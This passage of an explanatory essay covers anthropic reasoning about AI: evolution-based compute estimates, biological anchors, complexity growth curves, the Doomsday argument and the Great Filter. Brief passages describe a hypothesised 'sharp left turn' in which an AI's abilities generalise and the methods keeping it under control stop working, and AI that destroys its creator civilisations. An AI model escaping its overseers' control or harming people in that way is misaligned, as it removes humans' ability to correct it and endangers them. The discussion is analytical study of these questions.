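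They also list ways in which evolution is an inefficient search for intelligence. A bigger brain needs more food and takes longer to mature, so natural selection often works against it. Where animals die young, they have little time to benefit from learning. Much of selection acts on the contest between parasites and immune systems, and the same lethal mutations keep recurring. An engineer could avoid all of this, and could set gradually harder tests so that the search doesn't get stuck. Shulman and Bostrom could not say how much this would reduce the computation needed. It might be by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and a reduction of 25 would make an otherwise infeasible project easy.

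### What hard evolution would add

Each of these totals is for one planet. If only one planet in $10^{20}$ gets from the first neurons to people, an engineer who reruns evolution should expect to need about $10^{20}$ attempts, which raises even the lowest total in the table from $10^{41}$ operations to $10^{61}$. Uncertainty about how easily intelligence evolves therefore makes it uncertain how much computation building AI would take.

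The multiplier includes only the improbable steps that the engineer would have to repeat. If the improbable step was the origin of life or of complex cells, a simulation that begins with neurons skips it. Intelligence could then be extremely rare in the universe without requiring much computation to evolve in a simulation.

If intelligence is rare because it requires several unlikely steps in a row, its rarity can also make evolving it in a simulation seem to need more computation than it does. Suppose a planet has a billion years in which to pass three steps, each of which takes 100 billion years on average. By the hard-steps formula, its chance of passing all three is about $0.01^3/3!$, or one in 6 million. An engineer who ran separate billion-year simulations would need about 6 million of them. But a simulation can continue past the point where a dying star would end life on the planet.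 A single simulation left running would pass the three steps after about 300 billion simulated years on average, using 300 times the computation of one billion-year run. Running a simulation for longer doesn't help if a single step takes $10^{20}$ times as long as the planet has, or if evolution gets permanently stuck on a poor design.

### The evolution anchor and actual training runs

In 2020 the researcher Ajeya Cotra used a similar calculation in a forecast of when AI would transform the world. She set out six guesses, which she called biological anchors, at how much computing it would take to train such a system. The highest was the evolution anchor, the computation that animals have performed since the first neurons. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, quotes her derivation. She assumed that the average ancestor computed about as much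 as a nematode worm and that about $10^{21}$ of them were alive at any time. Together they performed about $10^{25}$ operations per second, and over a billion years, or roughly $10^{16}$ seconds, this comes to

$$10^{16} \times 10^{25} = 10^{41}.$$

Like Shulman and Bostrom's figure, Cotra's estimate leaves out the environment, which was Sempere's concern. In *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, Ahuja and Schmidt found that omission hard to quantify. They checked the rest of the estimate by calculating how much computation the sunlight reaching Earth could have powered. The limit is $2 \times 10^{40}$ operations if living things computed no more efficiently than a human body, and $6 \times 10^{40}$ if they matched the efficiency of a human brain. Both are slightly below Cotra's estimate. These limits apply only to the computation done by the animals themselves,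 and simulating their world could take more.

Cotra's forecast centred on the 2050s. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander writes that this now looks about twenty years too late, although she was close on how fast spending would rise and the price of computing would fall. Her main mistake was to expect algorithms to become about 30% more efficient a year, when their efficiency roughly tripled a year. The evolution anchor made little difference to her forecast, because the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancelled out.

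The largest training run that the research group Epoch AI had listed by mid-2026 was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's xAI, at about $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relays a *New York Times* estimate of nearly $10^{27}$ for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took no more than $10^{26}$, according to a company statement relayed by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*, though a commenter replied that the strongest ones may be exceptions.

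So the evolution anchor is about a hundred trillion times larger than the biggest of these runs. The computing used for the leading models has grown about fivefold a year, and at that rate would take another 20 years to reach $10^{41}$. A final training run is only part of the computing that engineers use in their search. Epoch AI estimates that most of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went into experiments. But even if all the experiments behind GPT-6 Astra had used a thousand times as much computing as its final run, the total would be $10^{30}$.

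A single human life is a closer match. A person has just under $10^{11}$ neurons and takes about $10^9$ seconds, or 30 years, to become an expert. By the table's figures, simulating those neurons for that long takes about $10^{23}$ operations if they are very simple and $10^{26}$ if their electrical behaviour is realistic. GPT-6 Astra's training used more operations than either estimate.

Engineers have built systems that do a good deal of expert work, though not yet reliably. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do, such as graphic design and planning research, and graded the results as they would a colleague's. GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 each averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including Claude Fable 5.2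 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two on Epoch AI's index of AI capabilities. None of the six met the standard for an employee on any task. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, asks whether a system is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and answers "almost" for Claude Fable 5.2.

### Finding intelligence again or copying it

These results differ from nearly all the other evidence in the debate because no selection effect produced them. We could only have found ourselves on a planet where intelligence had evolved, but we would still exist if every attempt to build AI had failed.

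In Shulman and Bostrom's Hard Intelligence world, workable algorithms are rare and no smooth path leads to them. Suppose someone in 2012 thought this world was as likely as one where good algorithms are plentiful, and gave engineers a 1% chance of getting as far as they now have in the Hard Intelligence world and a 50% chance in the other. That person should now be 98% sure that good algorithms are plentiful. Alexander reports that since 2020 models have mostly improved in step with the computing and algorithms behind them, which also suggests that a smooth path exists.

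But language models learn from human writing, which didn't exist until evolution had already produced human minds. Models may therefore be reusing what evolution found. If so, they would be likely to succeed even if blind search almost never finds intelligence. If engineers in the Hard Intelligence world had a 40% chance of getting this far by copying, the same person should move only from 50% to about 56%.

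Copying can't be the whole explanation, because writing doesn't contain the ability to learn from it. A chimpanzee raised among books would not learn to read them. Engineers had to find a learning method that could turn text into skill, and they found one without working out how the brain does it. This is evidence that such methods are not extremely rare, at least for learners with a large body of text to study. It is weaker evidence about how often planets with worm-like animals go on to produce a species that writes.

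This matters less than it seems for the feasibility of AI, because Shulman and Bostrom's multiplier applies only to an engineer who has to search as evolution did. An engineer who can copy a working example doesn't have to repeat the failures on other planets. The selection effect guarantees that there is something to copy, since any civilisation that tries to build AI has its own members as working examples. AI could therefore be fairly easy to build even if intelligence is hard to evolve.

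It could matter more for how far AI can go beyond its examples. Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, describes one way for a model to improve on what people wrote. The model produces many answers, a checker picks out the better ones, and the model trains on those and repeats the process. This works as long as the checker can recognise real improvements. The rules of chess determine who won, and a program can check a mathematical proof, so in those fields the method can improve a model a great deal. For a scientific theory or a military strategy, Pope expects the checker's scores to drift away from the answers' actual quality. The November test fits this distinction. Hong found that on research tasks, models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and preferred their own work to better work by people. Progress in fields where answers can be checked is therefore better evidence about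 finding intelligence again than fluent general knowledge, which could owe much more to copying.

### One hard module and one easy one

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI, suggested in *Computation complexity of AGI design* that the speed of human evolution and its luck might have the same explanation. Her model divides human intelligence into an easy module, $E$, which natural selection can improve in small steps, and a hard module, $H$, which is so complex that neither evolution nor engineers would be likely to find it by search.

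1. Before the lucky event, an early version of $E$ evolves alongside $h$, a crude substitute for $H$ that works only in a narrow range of situations.
2. In some chimpanzee-like ancestor, $H$ appears by an extraordinary fluke and takes over from $h$.
3. Natural selection now has a reason to adapt $E$ to its new partner, and quickly turns the animal into a modern human.

The model fits the hard-steps dates, which allow for one hard step since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. It also explains why so much changed so soon afterwards. Kosoy thought hands, an $E$-like feature that she dated to about 100 million years ago, might be a problem for the model. If hard steps are normally far apart, it might seem suspicious that such a useful feature was in place so soon before $H$. She thought trees could survive for another 600 million years, and judged that 100 million years was not short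 enough by comparison to rule the model out. If gaps averaged 600 million years, about 15% of them would be 100 million years or shorter.

Her reason for thinking that $H$ is hard to find comes from the theory of computation. She measures the complexity of a design $x$ by taking every program $p$ that could produce it, and finding the smallest value of

$$L(p) + \log T(p),$$

where $L(p)$ is the length of the program and $T(p)$ is its running time. She conjectures that this number is large for any general intelligence, because a machine that could solve every problem resembles other things that mathematicians have shown to be impossible or suspect of being intractable. Commenters found weaknesses in this. A problem can become impossibly hard for enormous cases and still be manageable at the size of a human mind, which Kosoy accepted. Another pointed out that the logarithm makes running time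 almost irrelevant beside length, so the formula doesn't capture the difficulty of a long search. A third thought that chimpanzees already show too many human traits for the hard step to have come after them. Kosoy herself later called her treatment of the selection effect "unforgivably oversimplified".

Kosoy concluded that engineers would have to reverse engineer the brain. They could then improve its easy module, or extract the hard one and write a new easy module around it. Language models were not built this way, so her model can be right only if training on human writing amounts to extracting $H$ from its products. In that case AI could become faster than people, with a better memory and wider knowledge, but it would stay at about the human level in whatever $H$ does. It would be strong evidence against her model if machines clearly surpassed the best human thinkers across many kinds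 of open-ended problem without new human examples to learn from.

### Whether AI will jump as humans did

Human ancestors split from those of chimpanzees 6 million years ago, a very short time for evolution, and the human lineage went on to build cities and spacecraft. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, takes this as a sign that small improvements to a mind can suddenly bring enormous gains. Some researchers go further and predict a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly become much more general and the methods that kept it under control stop working.

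Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, replies that evolution did not select for anything like human success until very recently. Once it did, the relevant abilities may have grown steadily. AI developers have been trying to make their systems useful all along, so he sees no reason to expect a similar shift in AI development.

Pope offers a different explanation, that culture removed a bottleneck. An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies, because it passes on little besides its genes. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments in a generation, while evolution makes one. Humans began to pass on some of what they learned, and even if only a ten-thousandth of it survived, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as genetic evolution. Pope argues that AI training doesn't waste learning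 on a comparable scale, because developers already put most of their effort into training large models rather than searching over millions of small ones that they then delete.

Pope argues that the human jump would be strong evidence that minds generally tend to improve suddenly if it had been unlikely without such a tendency. But culture made the jump nearly certain either way, so he thinks it is no evidence at all. He still considers very fast progress possible, for instance if AI systems take over AI research or gather their own training data. He expects those processes to be less abrupt than the human jump and easier to study in advance.

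In his *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence For the Sharp Left Turn*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz says that if civilisation had instead taken millions of years of steady improvement, we would surely think a sudden jump in AI less likely. He argues that civilisation's actual sudden jump must therefore be some evidence for one in AI. Pope answers that such a slow history is close to impossible.

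The two positions are closer than they look. Suppose a human jump was 99.9% likely if minds have a general tendency to improve suddenly, and 90% likely without one because of culture. A slow history would have made the tendency 100 times less probable relative to its absence. The fast history that we observe makes it only 1.1 times more probable. Mowshowitz is right that the human case is evidence, and Pope is right that it should hardly change anyone's mind. In the exchange that followed, Mowshowitz agreed that if the jump was bound to happen, people should discuss the mechanisms behind it instead of citing evolution. (The selection effect adds little here. Observers had to find that their ancestors became intelligent, but not that it happened quickly.)

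Mowshowitz's stronger objection is that AI systems that do AI research, or create training data for their successors, would be doing much the same thing humans did when they began to teach their children. If a system could match a human researcher, many fast copies of it might speed up the research by orders of magnitude. That speedup wouldn't require recreating the imbalance between genes and learning that Pope describes.

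Something like Pope's bottleneck may also exist in today's AI. The researcher Steven Byrnes pointed out in the same debate that language models, unlike people, could not go on learning by themselves. A model loses most of what it works out during a task when the task ends, unless its developers use the record to train a later model. Epoch AI saw a similar limit in early experiments, where models' scores in a long board game, *Earthborne Rangers*, hardly improved with repeated play. GPT-6 Astra and other leading models now beat the median human on average, though a high score alone doesn't show that they learn from one game to the next. If millions of copies of a model could reliably keep and share what each had learned, progress might speed up for much the same reason that it did when humans acquired culture. How sudden that would be depends on how much useful learning models now lose, which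 developers can measure directly.

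## Extrapolating the growth of complexity

Other forecasters draw a curve through the whole history of life and technology, not just the human jump, and extend it into the future. Complexity has no agreed unit, so each had to choose what to count, and that choice greatly affects the forecast.

### Milestones that crowd towards the present

The inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, counts major innovations, which he calls paradigm shifts. The first cells took billions of years, *Homo sapiens* took hundreds of thousands, and by 2001 a paradigm shift took only a few years. He explains the acceleration by feedback, since each stage supplies better tools for the next. He estimated that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. (Doubling every decade for a century gives about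 15,000 years, but he also expected the doublings to come faster.)

Kurzweil later drew on a list of 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that the physicist Theodore Modis had compiled from thirteen sources. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, explains how he turns the list into a measure of complexity. He assumes that all the milestones are equally important, and that a milestone's importance is the complexity it added multiplied by the time until the next one. The complexity added by milestone $i$ is then

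$$\Delta C_i \propto \frac{1}{\Delta T_i},$$

where $\Delta T_i$ is the gap before milestone $i+1$. On this definition, "complexity" measures only how soon the next milestone came.

Korotayev (2018), in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*, fitted a curve to nearly the same list. With $y$ for the number of milestones per year and $t$ for the calendar year, he found

$$y = \frac{2.054}{2029-t},$$

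which accounts for 99.9% of the variation. This is a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a definite date. The physicist Alexander Panov had independently compiled a different list, using none of the same sources, and Korotayev's fit to it reaches infinity in 2027. Korotayev doesn't expect infinitely fast change. He thinks these dates mark the point after which change will start to slow.

The close fit is less impressive than it looks. If each milestone on a list is half as long ago as the one before, then a milestone $x$ years ago is followed by the next one $x/2$ years later. The rate is therefore $2/x$ milestones per year, which is almost exactly Korotayev's equation. Anyone who knows the recent past in more detail than the distant past might compile such a list, and the curve would always reach infinity near the compiler's lifetime.

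In a later chapter, *How Singular Is the Twenty-First-Century Singularity?*, Korotayev accepts that biased perception can produce a hyperbola, but argues that real acceleration explains most of this one. The similarity of the two lists gives his argument some support. But both compilers were looking back from about 2000, so using different sources would not have removed a bias caused by when they were writing.

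World population is a better test, because nobody chose the figures for their importance. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted a hyperbola to two thousand years of estimates, which reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The curve fitted well until the early 1970s, but growth then slowed. In the mid-2020s the world had a little over 8 billion people.

Modis himself expects change to slow down. An exponential curve and an S-shaped one fit his data about equally well, apart from the latest point. The exponential predicted five new milestones between 2009 and 2021, while the S-curve predicts the next two in about 2033 and 2078. Modis counts no milestones since the 1990s that compare with the internet or nuclear energy. This is weak evidence of a slowdown, because the person who chooses the milestones also decides whether a new one has occurred. Modis suggests that AI could form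 part of the 2033 milestone, but someone else might already have counted AI as a milestone.

### A clock made of genes

In *Genome increase as a clock for the origin and evolution of life* (2006), the geneticist Alexei Sharov measures complexity by the amount of DNA that has a function and doesn't merely duplicate other DNA. Total DNA would be a poor measure because some single-celled organisms have far more of it than humans do. His five data points run from about 500,000 DNA letters in the earliest simple cells to 480 million in mammals. The fitted line rises 7.8-fold per billion years, doubling about every 340 million years. *Life Before Earth* (Sharov and Gordon, 2013) gives a doubling time of 376 million years.

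Extending the line back to a single DNA letter puts the origin of life at 9.7 billion years ago, more than twice the age of the Earth. Sharov and Gordon conclude that life began elsewhere and reached Earth through space. Chris Adami, a reviewer of the 2006 paper, objected that his marathon times had improved just as steadily, but he was not foolish enough to use them to predict when he would break the speed of sound. *Earth before life* (Marzban et al., 2014) showed that the data are consistent with an origin on Earth if the dates have errors of about half a billion years.

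The line can also be checked against the ancestor of all living things. At 4.2 billion years ago, it gives a genome of about 80,000 letters, or roughly 80 genes of the usual bacterial length. Another reviewer, Arcady Mushegian, cited reconstructions of that ancestor with 600 to 1,000 genes. If those are right, complexity grew quickly at first and then much more slowly, so there is no constant rate to extrapolate. The early points on the line are also doubtful because Sharov took them from the smallest genomes alive today, which belong mostly to parasites that may have lost genes.

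Sharov and Gordon change what they measure as they approach the present. Brain size in the human lineage doubled about every 3 million years, the number of Chinese characters about every 825 years, and the number of scientific papers and patents every 15 to 25 years. They expect civilisation's complexity to keep doubling about every 20 years, without a singularity. But each faster rate is for a different quantity, so the sequence can't show that any one of them accelerated.

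### Modes of economic growth

Economic output can at least be measured in a single unit over a long period. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, uses estimates of world output over two million years, expressed as the number of people it could support at subsistence level. He fits three periods of steady exponential growth to these estimates and adds the earlier growth of animal brains for comparison.

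| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 150-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140-fold |

Dividing 6.3 years by each of these speed-ups gives a next mode in which the economy doubles every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks. Hanson thought this could begin within a century, though in a later abstract he writes only that the pattern "weakly suggests" such a mode. The estimate depends on three ratios, one of which compares an economy's growth with that of brains, and on how he joins the periods. His alternative model fits almost as well and gives doubling times from under three weeks to four years.

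Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, replaces separate modes with continuous acceleration. If $y$ is world output, its growth rate is

$$\frac{1}{y}\frac{dy}{dt} = s\,y^{B},$$

plus a term for steady gains or losses and another for random shocks. When $B$ is above zero, a larger economy grows faster, which makes sense if more people and wealth produce more new ideas. Roodman estimates $B$ at 0.55 from figures going back to 10,000 BCE, so each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by about 46%. Output then reaches infinity, with a median date of 2047. He doesn't take this literally, and reads it as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest.

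Recent growth doesn't fit either model well. Hanson's fit implies that industry should by now be shortening the doubling time of world output from about 15 years towards 6.3, but output took 19 years to double from 2000 to 2019.

### Limits to growth

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) objects that fast growth often levels off, as population growth did, and that good ideas become harder to find. Between 1971 and 2014, the number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the productivity of semiconductor research fell 18-fold. Companies maintained the pace only by putting far more people and money into research.

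Kurzweil accepts that any one technology reaches its limits, but argues that another then takes over. In computing this had happened four times by 2001, as machines moved from mechanical parts to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, but that doesn't guarantee it will happen again. Roodman replies more generally that growth can accelerate even while research becomes less productive, provided that enough additional resources go into it. Human population growth is unlikely to supply those resources for much longer, but AI systems that do research might. The strength of Thorstad's objection therefore depends on whether AI adds to research faster than the remaining problems get harder, and the history of life provides no measurement of either.

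### Pushed upwards or spreading out

The palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould argued in *Full House* (1996) that complexity could rise without anything pushing it upwards. He compared evolution to a drunkard who staggers at random beside a wall. The drunkard can't go through the wall, so over time he tends to end up further from it. Life similarly began near the minimum complexity a living thing can have, so it had room to spread only towards greater complexity.

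If each step is equally likely to go towards or away from the wall, the average distance from the wall after $n$ steps is about $0.8\sqrt{n}$. That is 8 steps after 100 and 80 after 10,000, so the average keeps rising, but more and more slowly. Many walkers stay near the wall, as bacteria have.

The biologist Daniel McShea calls a trend of this kind passive. He calls a trend driven if lineages tend to become more complex wherever they start. In a driven trend, the minimum complexity should usually rise too, and increases from ancestor to descendant should outnumber decreases, even far from the lower limit on complexity. McShea compared mammals with their ancestors by how much the vertebrae along each spine differ from one another, and found no general tendency for the spine to become more complex.

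Sharov's data can't show whether most lineages tend to become more complex, because he deliberately chose the groups whose genomes had grown fastest. He left out plants partly because their genomes had grown more slowly. The functional genome of thale cress, a small flowering plant, is only about a third the size of a mammal's, although by his dates flowering plants and mammals appeared at about the same time. The largest genomes in a group can get larger as the group diversifies, even if the genomes of most lineages don't grow.

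In 2023 Michael Wong, Robert Hazen and colleagues proposed a general law that would give complexity a push. It concerns functional information. If $F(E)$ is the fraction of all possible arrangements of a system that perform some function at least as well as level $E$, the functional information is

$$I(E) = -\log_2 F(E).$$

If one in a thousand random RNA molecules binds weakly to a target and only one in a billion binds strongly, weak binding represents about 10 bits of functional information and strong binding about 30. Wong, Hazen and colleagues propose that functional information increases whenever many arrangements of a system undergo selection for a function, and they apply this to minerals and stars as well as to life.

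The biologist Robert Root-Bernstein replied in 2024 that evolution is not driven towards greater information and complexity. The law is also hard to test, because nobody can count the possible arrangements of a cell or say what fraction of them would work. The amount of functional information also depends on which function is measured. A cave fish that loses its eyes has lost functional information about seeing, but may have gained some about surviving on little food. Even if the law is right, it contains no rate, so we can't use it to predict how long the next doubling will take.

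### A rise that observers were bound to see

Gould's drunkard shows how the average complexity of all lineages could rise. An observation selection effect can also make one lineage's past look like a steady climb. As a toy model, suppose a lineage's complexity goes up or down by one unit at each step, with equal chance. The lineage dies out if its complexity falls to 0 and produces observers if it reaches $H$.

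From height $x$, a fair walk reaches $H$ before 0 with probability $x/H$. After a step up, that probability becomes $(x+1)/H$. So among the walks that eventually produce observers, the share of steps from height $x$ that go up is

$$\frac{\tfrac{1}{2}(x+1)/H}{x/H} = \frac{x+1}{2x}.$$

Among lineages that reach $H$, the share of steps from height $x$ that go down is $(x-1)/2x$, so the average step is $1/x$ upwards. At height 5, for example, 60% of the steps are up and 40% are down. If $H$ is 100 and lineages start at height 1, 99 in 100 die out before reaching it. Observers in the surviving lineage find that their ancestors' complexity tended to rise at every height, and might well infer a law of progress. But once the lineage has reached $H$, its next step is equally likely to go up or down.

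In this version the climb slows with height, but it becomes steady if we also fix the date. Suppose we ignore extinction and look only at walks that are 20 units above their start after exactly 100 steps. Every such walk has 60 steps up and 40 down, and the average gain across these walks is 0.2 units at every step. If height is the logarithm of complexity, this is exponential growth of the kind Sharov describes.

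A fair walk ends at 20 about 1% of the time, while a driven walk that goes up 60% of the time ends there about 8% of the time. Among the walks that end there, every ordering of the 60 ups and 40 downs is equally probable in both cases. The observers therefore can't tell from the record which walk they are on, although the average next step is 0 on the fair walk and 0.2 on the driven one. Under SIA, their existence would favour the driven walk by about 7.5 to 1, but under SSA, with only such observers in the reference class, it would favour neither.

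The model shows that a steady rise in complexity among our ancestors would be poor evidence of a real trend. It doesn't show that the rise on Earth was luck, and Kurzweil's feedback and natural selection are both plausible causes of a real trend. But the milestone lists consist largely of events in our own ancestry. Between the first primates and the invention of agriculture, nearly all of Modis's milestones are stages in human evolution. He acknowledges that his list takes a human point of view, which he regards as the one that counts.

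### Evidence from other lineages and recent centuries

Complexity had to rise in humans' own ancestry for humans to exist and observe it, so a rise in other lineages would be better evidence of a general trend. Sharov estimates that functional genomes grew 1.9-fold per billion years in archaea and 2.5-fold in bacteria, far more slowly than on his main line. Even these estimates compare the smallest known genomes with the largest, which would produce an apparent rise in any group whose genome sizes had diversified. Eugene Koonin, another of his reviewers, saw no evidence that the maximum genome size of such cells had increased since early in their history.

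Brains are better evidence of a trend, because octopuses, crows and elephants became more intelligent on separate branches, although the ancestor they share may have arisen by luck. The size of the largest brains doubled about 16 times in 550 million years. But this again counts only the largest brains of each period, and a doubling time of 34 million years is no use for forecasting AI.

Growth since observers appeared is also free of the selection effect, but this depends on who counts as an observer. Hunter-gatherers could have wondered about their future whether or not anyone ever invented farming, so the speed-ups from farming and industry are fair evidence if the reference class includes them. If it includes only people who can fit curves to economic statistics, those speed-ups may have been necessary for observers to exist.

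The 20th century avoids this problem, because there were already economists in 1900. Using only data up to that year, Hanson's alternative model predicts that world output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and his preferred model predicts 22-fold. Output actually grew 37-fold. The alternative model's result is impressive, but Hanson chose the form of both models after seeing how the century turned out.

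AI forecasters can measure what they want to predict. Computing for the leading models grows fivefold a year and their algorithms' efficiency roughly triples, so effective computing grows 15-fold a year, doubling about every three months. These trends could end if money or chips run short, but forecasters would notice within a year or two, whereas a curve fitted over billions of years could be off by a decade and still fit just as well. Forecasters also need to link growth in computing to what models can do, which they can do with tests of the models' abilities but not with a count of evolutionary milestones.

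Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* includes the argument that, because growth has sped up greatly in the past and nobody fully understands why, we should give some probability to its happening again. That is a good reason not to treat today's growth rate as permanent, but it doesn't tell us when growth might speed up again. Hanson's various ways of extending his preferred model put the next transition anywhere from 1976, which had already passed when he wrote, to 2120.

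## What our place in time implies about machine successors

Growth curves give at best a loose date for the arrival of machine minds. Other arguments start not from trends but from the facts that we are alive now, before such minds exist, and that we see no sign in the sky of any built by other civilizations.

### The Doomsday argument

The Doomsday argument estimates $N$, the number of humans who will ever be born, from one person's birth rank $k$, their place in the order of all human births. Brewer and colleagues put the rank of people alive today at about 50 billion, though the figure depends on which ancestors count as human. Under SSA, with all humans in the reference class, you are equally likely to have any rank from 1 to $N$, so

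$$P(k \mid N) = \frac{1}{N} \quad \text{for } N \ge k,$$

and the probability is zero if $N$ is smaller than $k$. Suppose you think that either 100 billion or 100 trillion humans will ever live, with equal probability. Your rank is a thousand times more probable on the smaller number, so the chance of the larger one falls from 50% to about 0.1%. With a log-uniform prior that extends far enough upwards, the chance that $N$ is more than $m$ times your rank is $1/m$. You could then be 95% sure that no more than a trillion humans will ever live.

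One objection to the Doomsday argument is that future people don't exist yet, so nobody alive now could have been one of them. *An Anthropic Argument against the Future Existence of Superintelligent Artificial Intelligence* (Pereira, 2017) quotes a reply by philosopher John Leslie. Three people receive an emerald in one century, and five thousand others receive one several centuries later. You have an emerald but don't know which century you are in. If everyone with an emerald bets on the later century, five thousand win and three lose, so that is the sensible bet even though the later group may not have been born yet. But in Leslie's example the five thousand are certain to exist at some point, whereas the Doomsday argument is about whether the later people will ever exist.

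Under SIA, the larger future gains weight because it contains a thousand times as many people you might have been. This exactly offsets the evidence from your early rank, so the two possibilities are back at 50% each.

Full indexical conditioning (FIC) leads to the same conclusion as SSA. Brewer and colleagues count your birth rank among your memories, so only one position in history could have been yours, however many people come later. The chance of drawing the person in that position is $1/N$. They describe the effect on very large values of $N$ as mild, though in the example above it is a factor of a thousand. They also accept the odd consequence that if a disaster left a single survivor who somehow knew she was the last human, the same formula would lead her to think that few people had lived before her. She could correct this with plenty of other evidence about the past, but we have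 much less evidence about the future.

If the reference class is *Homo sapiens*, a small $N$ could equally mean that civilisation ends or that machines soon replace people. If the class also includes machine minds, the argument counts against there ever being many of them.

### Why we are not superintelligent machines

Pereira argues for the wider class, which he takes to include every conscious observer at any place or time. Animals vastly outnumber people, so humans already look like an unlikely draw from this class. He therefore weights each moment of experience by the size of the mind that has it. He compares this to picking a random point on the Earth's surface, which is more likely to fall in an ocean than in a country even though there are more countries than oceans.

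By "superintelligent" he means as far above the cleverest human as that human is above a mouse. His argument has three premises. If people create one superintelligent AI, many more will follow. If there are many, they will have most of the conscious experience there ever is. But we should expect our own experience to be fairly typical, so such machines probably don't have most of it. He concludes that people will probably never create them. He adds that human-level AI also becomes less likely, because progress might stop at any point below superintelligence. However, engineers have since come close enough to human-level AI for direct evidence to matter more.

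Suppose there is a 50% chance that superintelligent machines will have a million times as much experience as all humans put together, and a 50% chance that such machines will never exist. Under Pereira's rule, being human reduces the chance that they will exist to about one in a million. Under SIA, the chance stays at 50%, because the number of people in our position is the same in both futures.

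Even without SIA, the result depends on several doubtful choices. If the class contains only observers who don't yet know whether anyone will build such machines, everyone in it is in our position and the argument doesn't work. The argument also requires humans to make up a good part of the class before machines are added. If animals have a million times as much experience as people, even by Pereira's weighting, then adding machines with as much experience as the animals would only halve our share, and being human would be very weak evidence against such machines. Pereira accepts that nobody knows how the totals compare.

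The machines might also not be conscious. Pereira replies that neurons fire as blindly as computers manipulate symbols, and that engineers could in any case copy whatever makes brains conscious. Even if this reply succeeds, his argument gives no reason to doubt that unconscious machines will replace people. Brewer and colleagues note another problem with this kind of reasoning. Being a conscious human is some evidence that humans make up a large share of all conscious beings, but this evidence best fits solipsism, the hypothesis that you are the only conscious being.

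### The Great Filter and what lies ahead

Astronomers see no civilisation spreading through space, so something must stop nearly all matter from producing one. In *The Simulation Hypothesis Undercuts the SIA/Great Filter Doomsday Argument*, Xu divides this Great Filter into two parts. Let $p_d$ be the chance that a star produces a civilisation at our stage, and $p_e$ the chance that such a civilisation goes on to spread. The absence of visible spreading civilisations shows only that $p_d \times p_e$ is very small. The filter is mostly behind us if $p_d$ is small and mostly ahead if $p_e$ is small.

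Someone might give a 30% chance that civilisations are common and usually spread visibly, a 10% chance that they are common but almost all stop at about our stage (a late filter), and a 60% chance that they are rare. We see no sign of other civilisations, which rules out the first possibility. Under SSA, with a reference class of people at our stage, the chance of a late filter then rises only from 10% to 14%.

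In *SIA doomsday* (Grace, 2010), the researcher Katja Grace argued that SIA places much of the filter ahead. Suppose you give a late filter only a 0.1% chance, but it would leave a million times as many civilisations at our stage as an early one. Under SIA, the odds become

$$\frac{0.001}{0.999} \times 10^6 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ to } 1$$

in favour of the late filter. SIA cancels the ordinary Doomsday argument because a longer human future adds nobody with our birth rank. It doesn't cancel this one, because a late filter means more civilisations that find themselves where we are.

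*Anthropic principles agree on bigger future* (Grace, 2010) finds that the other rules often lead to the same conclusion. It reports that full non-indexical conditioning also makes a late filter more probable. Under SSA, the result depends on the reference class. If the class includes people at later stages, a late filter becomes more probable because it would make us a larger share of the class, which is the Doomsday argument again. If the class includes only people at our stage, this shift disappears.

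Grace's conclusion also depends on when other civilisations arose. *SIA won't doom you* objects that all arguments about the filter depend on time, and that we know roughly how old our galaxy is. If a million civilisations had all reached our stage in the past century, none would have had time to spread, so their number would be no sign of danger. The conclusion therefore requires the extra assumption that many of them arose long before us, which is plausible because many planets are much older than Earth.

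Xu, whose post is based on interviews with Carl Shulman, argues that SIA also undermines the conclusion if advanced civilisations can simulate people like us. Suppose that, per galaxy, a civilisation that spreads creates a trillion times as many simulated people in our apparent situation as there would be real ones under a late filter. SIA then favours spreading and simulating by a trillion to one, so we have no strong reason to think that unsimulated civilisations usually fail. A commenter on Cook's *Replicating and extending the grabby aliens model* (2022) pointed out that this is little comfort if we are in a simulation that is likely to be short.

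### Whether AI could be the filter

The astronomer Michael Garrett proposed in 2024 that the filter might be AI. In *AI may be to blame for our failure to make contact*, published in The Conversation, he suggests that few civilisations may survive superintelligence. On his account, AI develops so quickly that it destroys or destabilises them before they have settled securely on more than one planet.

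But an AI that replaced its makers might spread through space. *UFAI cannot be the Great Filter* (UFAI means "unfriendly AI") quotes Robin Hanson's remark that the disaster "can't be an unfriendly super-AI, because that should be visible". To explain the empty sky, AI would have to destroy civilisations and then almost always perish or stay at home. If AIs had destroyed a million civilisations in our galaxy, and one in a thousand of those AIs had spread, a thousand would have expanded through space.

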